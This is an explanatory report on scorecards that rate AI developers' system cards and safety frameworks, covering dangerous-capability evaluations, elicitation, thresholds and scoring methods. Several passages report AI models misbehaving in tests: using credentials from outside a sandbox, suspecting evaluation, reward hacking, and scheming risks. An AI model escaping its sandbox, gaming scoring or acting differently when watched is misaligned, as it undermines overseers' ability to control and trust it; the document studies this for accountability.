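# Scorecards that rate AI developers' system cards

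## System cards and the groups that grade them

A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it applied. Some developers call it a model card. The cards are long and technical. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages. Since 2023, several outside groups have used these cards, and the safety policies behind them, to produce scorecards, which rate several developers on the same questions. The main scorecards are AI Lab Watch, AI Safety Claims, SaferAI's ratings, the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

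### What a system card contains

One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a language model the company released in September 2026. Its summary begins with dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic distinguishes between capabilities related to making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and those related to making novel ones (CB-2). It treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because the model differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

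CB-1 and CB-2 are thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Much of a system card leads up to deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, and it is often hard to follow how the developer got from the test results to the decision. In the biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, a November 2026 model, specialists worked on scientific scenarios with the model's help and graders assessed their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results and agrees with the decision, but asks what higher number would have changed it.

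Mowshowitz also disputes the same card's decision on AI research. Anthropic had reported in the Opus 5.5 card that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and for Mythos 5.2 it again declined to say that the relevant threshold had been crossed. A few days earlier, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimate concerned a different internal model, but he thinks the two models are close enough in ability that Anthropic's confidence is unwarranted.

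A test result also depends on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through tools, prompting or versions trained not to refuse. With poor elicitation, a capable model can look harmless. The analyst Zach Stein-Perlman gives an extreme case in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. Meta ran a set of hacking tests, saw low scores and concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Other researchers then let the model reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman found a smaller gap at Anthropic, which reported 21% for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of a test of AI research skill, while METR had got 51% from the same model. Anthropic attributed the difference to infrastructure and said the scores were not directly comparable. When Anthropic tested how well Opus 5.5 could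 run a simulated covert influence campaign, it used a variant with reduced safety training so that refusals would not hide the model's ability.

Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. For cybersecurity, it relies on classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block more than strictly necessary while it works on reducing false alarms. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

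The alignment findings concern a different danger, that the model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from such behaviour as low for Opus 5.5. It tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

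Most recent cards also report safety testing by people outside the developer. METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on alignment tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic says only that external findings on AI research ability were consistent with its own conclusion.

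Other developers arrange their cards differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and lists in them which tests bear on which threshold. Mowshowitz remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of any card is there in case something goes wrong and otherwise looks as expected. Anyone comparing developers therefore has to find the same few facts in documents that have different layouts and names for similar levels of danger.

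### Safety frameworks and outside tests

A system card reports on something a developer has already done, whereas a safety framework is the developer's standing commitment about which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

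The frameworks set out the thresholds that the cards apply. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it can give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The "Critical" level includes models that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before a High model is released, and also during development for a Critical model.

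METR found measures against misuse in all twelve frameworks, but thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting development in eight and a commitment to full elicitation in seven. All twelve also provided for their own revision, so a company can change a commitment before it has to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger levels. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, includes Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) among the companies that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework but had not done so.

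Some of this is no longer voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 add other state provisions. The Future of Life Institute gives its graders all four texts as a baseline for companies' obligations.

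An outside test measures a model without needing a document from its developer. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched one such project, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. It runs models through 17 benchmarks, 12 of them developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, and publishes the results. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control over them.

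External testing in a system card falls between the two. Outsiders run the tests, but the developer decides what access they get and how much of their findings to include in the card.

### The scorecards

**AI Lab Watch** is the work of one person, Stein-Perlman, who listed actions that developers should take to improve safety and rated the companies on them using the public record as a whole. He announced the site in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) and described it as unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. About a year later he replaced the first scorecard with one whose content he had redone from scratch (Stein-Perlman, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*).

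Stein-Perlman's second site, **AI Safety Claims**, opened in May 2025 and deals with system cards most directly. He reads what a company reports about its dangerous capability evaluations and asks whether the results support its conclusions. The Future of Life Institute checked both sites for its July 2026 report and found that he had not updated either since September 2025.

**SaferAI**, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, bases its ratings mainly on companies' safety frameworks. Chow (2024) reported the first release in TIME in October 2024 and wrote that the founder, Siméon Campos, wanted to set a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI rated twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, and the organisation last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has published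 a similar but smaller rapid review, which scored companies' safety policies in percentages.

**The AI Safety Index** is run by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect evidence from system cards, frameworks, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies, and a panel of outside experts assigns letter grades. The Index is active, with two editions a year. The press reports the grades as news. For example, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) listed which companies had moved up, moved down or failed. Each edition has a cut-off date for evidence. For the July 2026 edition it was 3 June, so none of the cards from September and November 2026 described above affected the grades.

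**The Foundation Model Transparency Index** comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and began in October 2023, before any of the other scorecards. It counts what developers make public about their models, including much that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The table sets the scorecards beside the first frameworks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | First safety framework from an AI company |
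| October 2023 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, first edition |
| April 2024 | Launch of AI Lab Watch |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree in Seoul to publish frameworks; Transparency Index, second edition |
| October 2024 | SaferAI's first ratings |
| November or December 2024 | AI Safety Index, first edition |
| May 2025 | New AI Lab Watch scorecard; launch of AI Safety Claims |
| July 2025 | New SaferAI ratings; AI Safety Index, second edition |
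| December 2025 | AI Safety Index, third edition |
| July 2026 | AI Safety Index, fourth edition; SaferAI update |

The Future of Life Institute lists the first AI Safety Index under November 2024, while the United Nations University dates it to 11 December. The dates for May 2025 come from the archive of Stein-Perlman's newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported the SaferAI ratings of July 2025.

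### What a score can measure

A safety score might measure a developer's disclosure, its practices, or the outcomes for its models, and the same finding can count differently under each. For example, when Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A rater of disclosure would give Anthropic credit for publishing that result. A rater of practice would ask whether Anthropic tested well and whether the production safeguards make up for the weakness. A rater of outcomes would mark the model down for its low refusal rate.

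Graders who work from documents can see what a company discloses but have to infer the rest. For example, an uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous or proxy task with and without a model's help. If a company runs a careful trial and keeps it secret, outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company that never ran one. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

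Even a single scorecard can mix practice and disclosure. The institute intends its Risk Assessment grade to reflect tests that companies have actually carried out, but one of the grade's six indicators covers how openly companies share their elicitation methods. SaferAI instead rates frameworks, which disclose what a company intends to do, so a well-written one can earn a high mark before anyone has had to act on it.

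A rater who grades outcomes can look at the model instead of the paperwork, but the evidence is mostly benchmark scores. The institute warns that these scores leave out much of the harm people suffer, such as self-harm after conversations with chatbots. Relying on benchmarks also means assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which Anthropic could not fully vouch for with Mythos 5.2.

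## One analyst's checks: AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims

Stein-Perlman rates AI developers' actions on one website, AI Lab Watch, and checks their arguments on another, AI Safety Claims. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other. In mid-2025, Anthropic had the highest score on AI Lab Watch, but Stein-Perlman found its reasoning about cyberattacks very unclear.

### How AI Lab Watch calculates a score

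In July 2025, AI Lab Watch covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Stein-Perlman scored each company on indicators grouped into seven categories. He weighted both the indicators and the categories by how much they currently matter for safety and how much they reveal about a company. Something important can therefore get a low weight if outsiders cannot measure it well. He acknowledges that the list is not exhaustive.

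The table gives the categories and their weights, with Anthropic's scores as an example. The last column is the weight multiplied by the score.

| Category | What a company should do | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test models for dangerous capabilities and prepare to check how they will behave when the stakes are high | 27% | 44% | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and undermine safety measures to gain power | 21% | 3% | 0.63 |
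| Boosting safety research | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop catastrophic misuse of models that customers reach online | 12% | 12% | 1.44 |
| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect models and code from the most capable hacking organisations | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
| Risk information sharing | Share information on incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 2.80 |
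| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety proving difficult | 6% | 14% | 0.84 |

The points add up to 27.47, which the site rounds to 27%. The same calculation gives 21% for Google DeepMind and 17% for OpenAI.

Scheming, misuse, extreme security and planning make up 51% of the total weight. In these categories, companies are mostly scored on whether they are ready for models more capable than the ones they had in 2025. For example, a company that cannot reliably prevent scheming should prepare to catch some scheming models and to use models safely even though they might be scheming. Anthropic earned 3.27 of the 51 points available in these four categories, less than Google DeepMind's 4.32. Its overall lead came from risk assessment and safety research.

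A category's weight is also a poor guide to how much the category separates the companies' overall scores. Scheming prevention has the second-largest weight, but every company scored between 2% and 8% on it, so it makes a difference of at most 1.3 points. Safety research has a smaller weight but makes a difference of up to 9.5 points, because scores ranged from 0% to 68%. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would stay in the same order, with about 26%, 20% and 15%. Anyone disputing the order would therefore do better to check the individual scores before the weights.

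### What counts as risk assessment

Risk assessment has the largest weight and draws most directly on system cards. Stein-Perlman asks for three things in it:

- **Model evaluations.** Tests such as biology questions or hacking challenges should show whether the model has a dangerous capability or, if not, how close it is.
- **Uplift trials.** These have the same purpose but involve people using the model, so they come closer to the way it would contribute to harm.
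- **Preparation for checking behaviour.** The developer should get ready to find out whether its models will act well in high-stakes situations. This concerns what a model would choose to do, whereas the other two concern what it is able to do.

In an earlier post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Stein-Perlman (2024) asked developers to publish their results in enough detail for others to run the same tests and compare scores. For trials with human participants, he wanted the published method to let an outside group more or less repeat the experiment. To check elicitation, he suggested that the team running the specialised tests for dangerous capabilities also run a general benchmark, because the team's score would be evidence of how well it can get a model to perform.

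Developers have good reasons not to publish all their tests. A biology test can itself contain dangerous information, and a published test can end up, with its answers, in the training data of later models. Stein-Perlman proposed that developers share such tests privately with each other, governments and outside evaluators, and publish a small, partly random sample with transcripts of the model's attempts.

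By this standard, a company that tests its models but doesn't publish the results gets little credit. Stein-Perlman noted in June 2025 that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber capabilities but did not share the results. Meta scored 1% for risk assessment.

A company can also improve its score by answering questions. For the first version of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman wanted developers to have a process for staff to raise safety concerns, including anonymously. In its safety framework, Anthropic promised a policy for reporting violations but did not describe it. An employee told him that the company had recently formalised the policy, that it met his criteria and that the next version of the framework would describe it. He updated the site and revised Anthropic's score. At that point no other developer had sent him substantive corrections, so a competitor's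 equally good policy could have gone uncredited.

### Whether the site needs numbers

When Stein-Perlman announced the 2025 version, he wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. On the site, he writes that he endorses "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights are largely judgement calls.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman had doubts about them, and said the presentation seemed to focus on the scores. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He thought they conveyed a lot of real information, and he didn't know how to make them less prominent without losing it. Oliver Habryka, who did some of the design, defended the numbers as a guide to a large amount of text, because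 readers can look for the categories where companies differ most, or where scores are unusually high or low, and read the details there.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to give percentages based on guesswork, and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Going by the method, a company would score 100% if it did everything on Stein-Perlman's list to his satisfaction. A lower score is the weighted share of the list that it has achieved. The score isn't the probability that a company's models are safe, and a company with twice another's score does not have half the risk.

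Very different companies can also get the same total. xAI and Microsoft both got 3%, but most of xAI's points came from sharing information about risks, while most of Microsoft's came from safety research. Habryka's defence works well here, because anyone who looks at the categories can see the difference. But the totals appear first on the page, and much of the gap between two of them can come from a single judgement. Anthropic led Google DeepMind by 6.4 points, and 4 of those came from Stein-Perlman's decision to give Anthropic 44% and Google DeepMind 29% for risk assessment.

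### From a test result to a safety conclusion

AI Lab Watch gives a developer credit for testing its models, but even a well-run test can fail to show that a model is safe. AI Safety Claims deals with this problem. As far as Stein-Perlman knew in May 2025, it was roughly the only analysis of companies' dangerous capability evaluations. He launched the site unfinished and planned to extend it to safeguards.

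In a system card, the argument that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous capability usually goes like this:

1. The developer identifies a way in which the model could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice to make a known biological weapon.
2. It chooses a proxy task that it can test safely, such as solving problems that come up in laboratory work.
3. It sets a cut-off score, on the assumption that any model able to help with the real harm would score at least that much.
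4. It tries to get the best performance out of the model.
5. The model scores below the cut-off.
6. The developer concludes that the model lacks the capability and can go on sale without the safeguards that the capability would require.

Let *t* be the cut-off, *b* the best score anyone could get from the model, and *m* the score the developer measured. The developer assumes that a dangerous model would have *b* ≥ *t*. If *m* is below *t* and close to *b*, then *b* is probably below *t* too, and the model isn't dangerous. The argument fails if the developer never says what *t* is, if poor elicitation leaves *m* far below *b*, or if *m* is above *t*.

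A high score takes away the developer's reason for saying that a model is safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the model might succeed at the proxy task and fail at the real one. Stein-Perlman separates the question of whether a model is dangerous from whether the developer's reasoning is sound. For example, he accepted that the Meta model with the badly run hacking tests had no dangerous cyber capabilities, but still considered Meta's reasoning totally wrong.

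Stein-Perlman's checks follow from the ways a developer's safety argument can fail. He looks for a statement of what result would have counted as dangerous, evidence of good elicitation, and a result that supports the conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 9 June 2025) concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results indicated safety, even though many of the results looked strong.

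### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025

OpenAI said some of its biology tests showed its models were close to its High threshold, but maintained that they had not reached it. For o3, it reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as nearly saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between strong models. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or clearly beat human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest dangerous capabilities and certainly did not rule them out. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion, or how it used test scores to estimate how much its models would help a novice.

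He found the same gap in OpenAI's hacking tests. These were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI argued that its models were not dangerous because they did not succeed often enough at professional-level challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without access to the internet. OpenAI did not say what success rate it would consider dangerous.

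Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported six multiple-choice tests on chemical and biological topics, with no human scores for comparison. The company's conclusion seemed to depend on open-ended testing, in which the model did not consistently or completely help people through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. The card gave no details of that testing, so a reader could not tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

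The model solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new hacking benchmark, which apparently set off an early warning that a later version might reach Google DeepMind's threshold within months. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman praised the tests but suspected that they had failed to draw out the model's full ability, because the card hardly mentioned elicitation and the model had no internet access. He expected the model would already do much better with good tools. Two weeks later he wrote that the results were low enough to suggest that the model wasn't dangerous, and complained only that Google DeepMind had not said what its cut-offs were.

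Anthropic's case is more complicated because it released two models together and gave only one of them stronger safeguards. It said that Claude Opus 4, which received the safeguards, might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need them. Anthropic's card for the two models has results from at least six biology tests, including virology tasks, questions about bioweapons and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the models. Many of these tests had cut-offs, but Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic mostly did not explain what the cut-offs meant or which tests had determined its conclusions. Anthropic often observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but he pointed out that a less capable model could still be dangerous.

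One of the six was an uplift trial, and the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes its design. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while the people with model access also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Of the seven companies the institute compared, only Anthropic had run such a trial. The trial measured something closer to real harm than a multiple-choice test does, but with so few people in each group, chance could easily change the size of the effect. Stein-Perlman objected to the amount of uplift that Anthropic would have counted as dangerous. He called that threshold absurd, along with the cut-off on the bioweapons questions. The June post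 gives no reasons for this judgment and refers readers to AI Safety Claims instead.

Anthropic's hacking results were also hard to interpret. Anthropic said its key indicators were attacks on computer networks, including three large simulated ones. The previous model, Sonnet 3.7, had succeeded on two of the three. For Opus 4, Anthropic reported only that performance was generally higher on all of them. Stein-Perlman inferred that Opus 4 must have performed well, and could not see how Anthropic had ruled out a dangerous capability.

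### How elicitation changes the result

Some of the largest differences came from the number of attempts a developer allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a model one try at each task when they tested its ability to do AI research. A user can often try several times and keep the best answer. Google DeepMind also counted a single try at first and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this ability. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

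Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts at each task and to count the task as passed if the model succeeded at least once. It reasoned that developers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. Under this rule, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. Stein-Perlman agreed with this reasoning, but he mentioned that someone at Anthropic whom he considered reasonable disagreed with him about using it for one software engineering benchmark.

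The gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores on the AI research test matters for a similar reason. Anthropic used its tests to argue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. On the part of the AI research test that METR had also run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24%, only 3 points above Anthropic's figure for the older Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic's and METR's figures for the older model differed by ten times as much. If elicitation explains most of that gap, the test is weak evidence of what either model could do. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* cautions that METR's way of reporting scores was complicated and that Stein-Perlman had not investigated it.

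Developers sometimes knew about these problems and did not fix them. After other researchers had shown how much tools and step-by-step reasoning improved the hacking scores of Meta's models, Meta published a new version of its tests. It listed the lack of both as a limitation but used the same method. Anthropic wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In the next card, it dropped the warning and said only that its models were below the cut-off.

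Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his elicitation examples because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that large errors occurred at several companies, but not how common such errors were. He checked for missing explanations more systematically, by going through the biology and hacking claims of all three developers.

### Other readings of the same tests

Other readers of the 2025 cards noticed the same missing explanations. A reviewer quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) wrote that companies usually left out the reasoning that connects a test to the risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, counted the kinds of biology tests the developers used. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's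 tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that models quickly reach near-maximum scores on such tests and that it is uncertain what those scores imply about real biological risk.

Epoch AI drew a more favourable conclusion about Anthropic. It considered the company largely justified in adopting stronger safeguards because the existing tests left so much uncertainty. It thought that reducing this uncertainty might require harder tests. This is compatible with Stein-Perlman's criticism, which was about the model that Anthropic released without those safeguards.

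Some readers of the June post disagreed with him about the cut-offs. One argued that very high ones are defensible because the tests don't require a model to remember things over a long project or to learn as it goes, so a model can do very well on a test and still be of little use to someone making a weapon. This is plausible for a project that takes months. But if the tests are such weak evidence of ability, a developer cannot use small differences between scores to separate a dangerous model from a safe one, and that reader could not explain why Anthropic had treated its two models differently. Another reader said that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown security flaws in software, and that anyone who could not get it to do so lacked skill. He offered no evidence, but if he was right, the published hacking scores were too low.

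In a comment under the post, Stein-Perlman wrote that good tests were better than nothing, but that he did not expect the results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. He thought the tests might help governments, though he didn't see how. He had written the criticism because companies were doing and interpreting the tests badly, and nobody else had written about it. He most wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy. Better elicitation and some form of accountability would take more effort.

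McCaslin and colleagues have since proposed a checklist for this kind of reporting, called STREAM, which lists the information outsiders need to review a test. Its first version covers question sets on chemistry and biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist. An item-by-item checklist leaves less to one analyst's judgement than Stein-Perlman's reading does, although a developer could complete every item and still draw the wrong conclusion.

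### What has changed since

The argument about biology changed within three months of the June post. By 27 August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) explained that to claim such a model is safe, a company has to stop extremists from misusing it online and from stealing it and running it themselves. The companies said that classifiers would block dangerous answers and that their security would prevent theft. A reader of system cards then has to judge how well those safeguards work, which a test of biological knowledge cannot show.

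Stein-Perlman stopped updating both sites in September 2025, so his scores and findings describe that year's companies and models. Most of the 2026 evidence on whether the faults continued is about Anthropic.

Cut-offs are still a problem. Zvi Mowshowitz asked about the biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision. Stein-Perlman had asked the same question about o3. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anthropic published more detailed definitions of its thresholds in August 2026, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), worried that the one for novel biological weapons had become too narrow, because it now covers only models that substitute for scarce human expertise. He also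 expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold.

Elicitation has improved somewhat. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous AI research and scheming. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 lists which tests bear on which threshold, which partly addresses the complaint that readers could not tell which results mattered.

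However, the tests are becoming less able to rule capabilities out. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat the best human performance on every one of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks. In one task, it made a small program run 399 times faster, compared with 190 times for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, because it could not yet replace the company's researchers, especially senior ones, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. As with o3's biology results a year before, the scores could no longer rule anything out. The decision depended on Anthropic's judgement of its own staff's work, though this time the company stated its reason and its doubts.

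Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports, which come closer to what Stein-Perlman had asked for. In its revised scaling policy, Anthropic says these reports will explain how a model's capabilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards fit together, and that it aims to have credible outsiders review them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026), an outside reviewer with access to some unpublished material, did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

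METR then revised its review to account for changes that Anthropic was expected to make. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still objected to the survey evidence, because its own research had found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument addressed what would happen if AI took over research entirely, but not how AI could greatly speed up research, and add to the danger, well before then.

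## Rubric scoring of safety frameworks: SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI rates what developers promise before testing a model, while Stein-Perlman's checks concern what they report afterward. It scores each company's safety framework against a rubric of 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

SaferAI excludes system cards from these ratings for three reasons. First, a framework commits a company to keep doing something, while a card or research paper may describe something it did only once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended searches for harmful behaviour in its models, but if the current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater cannot know whether it continues. Second, companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting every document could favour the larger ones. Third, cards vary so much in detail, even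 between models from the same company, that SaferAI did not think it could score them consistently.

The exact wording of a framework now has legal consequences too. Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published commitments, and vague commitments are harder to break.

### The criteria and the scale

SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It groups them into four equally weighted dimensions, listed in the order a careful company would address them.

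In risk identification, the company works out which dangers exist and how each could lead to harm. In risk analysis and evaluation, it sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Ideally this includes both a probability and an amount of damage, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in losses. The company then turns the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. Each pair sets a level of capability and how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches it, for instance by keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%. Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves and how the company monitors whether they still work. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

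For each criterion, SaferAI has a checklist of things the framework should contain, and gives one of seven scores.

| Score | How the framework deals with the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | A minimal reference with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial coverage with few details |
| 50% | Moderate coverage with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including difficult cases |
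| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps on the scale are smaller at the ends because SaferAI wants to separate a company that ignores a subject from one that barely mentions it. A company that writes "we may consider" gets less credit than one that writes "we will". A company can earn the score for some criteria in two ways, and SaferAI counts the better one, so a company that does not run rigorous tests itself can still get full marks if it has outsiders run them.

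SaferAI's raters see only the text of a company's framework. However, SaferAI's full descriptions of these levels often refer to how complete a company's implementation appears, and Semafor told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented a measure in an exemplary way.

### From a sentence to a score

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has described the most risk it will accept in each area. A description in words, such as a scenario, is enough. In its framework, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes that it says it must strive to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. SaferAI gave Meta 75% on this criterion.

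To find out how much that score adds to Meta's total, one multiplies the weights at each level of the rubric. Risk analysis and evaluation is 25% of the total, and setting a risk tolerance is 35% of that dimension. Within it, 80% is for defining the tolerance and 20% for the process by which the company chose it. The definition in words is one of three equal parts of the 80%. The criterion's share of the total is therefore

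0.25 × 0.35 × 0.80 × ⅓ ≈ 0.023, or 2.3%.

Meta scored 75%, which is worth 1.75 points. xAI got 50%, or 1.17 points, because it named a level of harm from misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind, which referred to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining it, got 10%, or 0.23 points. Meta leads Google DeepMind by about 1.5 points on this criterion, more than the one-point difference between their totals of 21% and 20%.

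The other two parts of the definition require numbers, and the companies scored almost nothing on them. OpenAI quantifies severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It got 10% because it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company expresses its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity.

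All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, with Meta highest at 22%. A company that described its tolerance perfectly in words, without giving numbers or explaining its choice, would score only 27%, so the low scores mostly reflect that companies don't quantify risk.

SaferAI has emphasised such numbers since its first ratings. *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, the post that presented those ratings, advises readers short of time to read only the section on quantitative risk tolerance. The case for numbers is that without them nobody can check whether a safeguard is strong enough. However, SaferAI acknowledges that estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe may require methods that do not yet exist. A company that invented a figure would also gain points without becoming any safer.

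### Who gives the scores

One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and another gave those for risk governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. The team read over 100 pages of frameworks and published more than 100,000 words explaining the scores and suggesting improvements.

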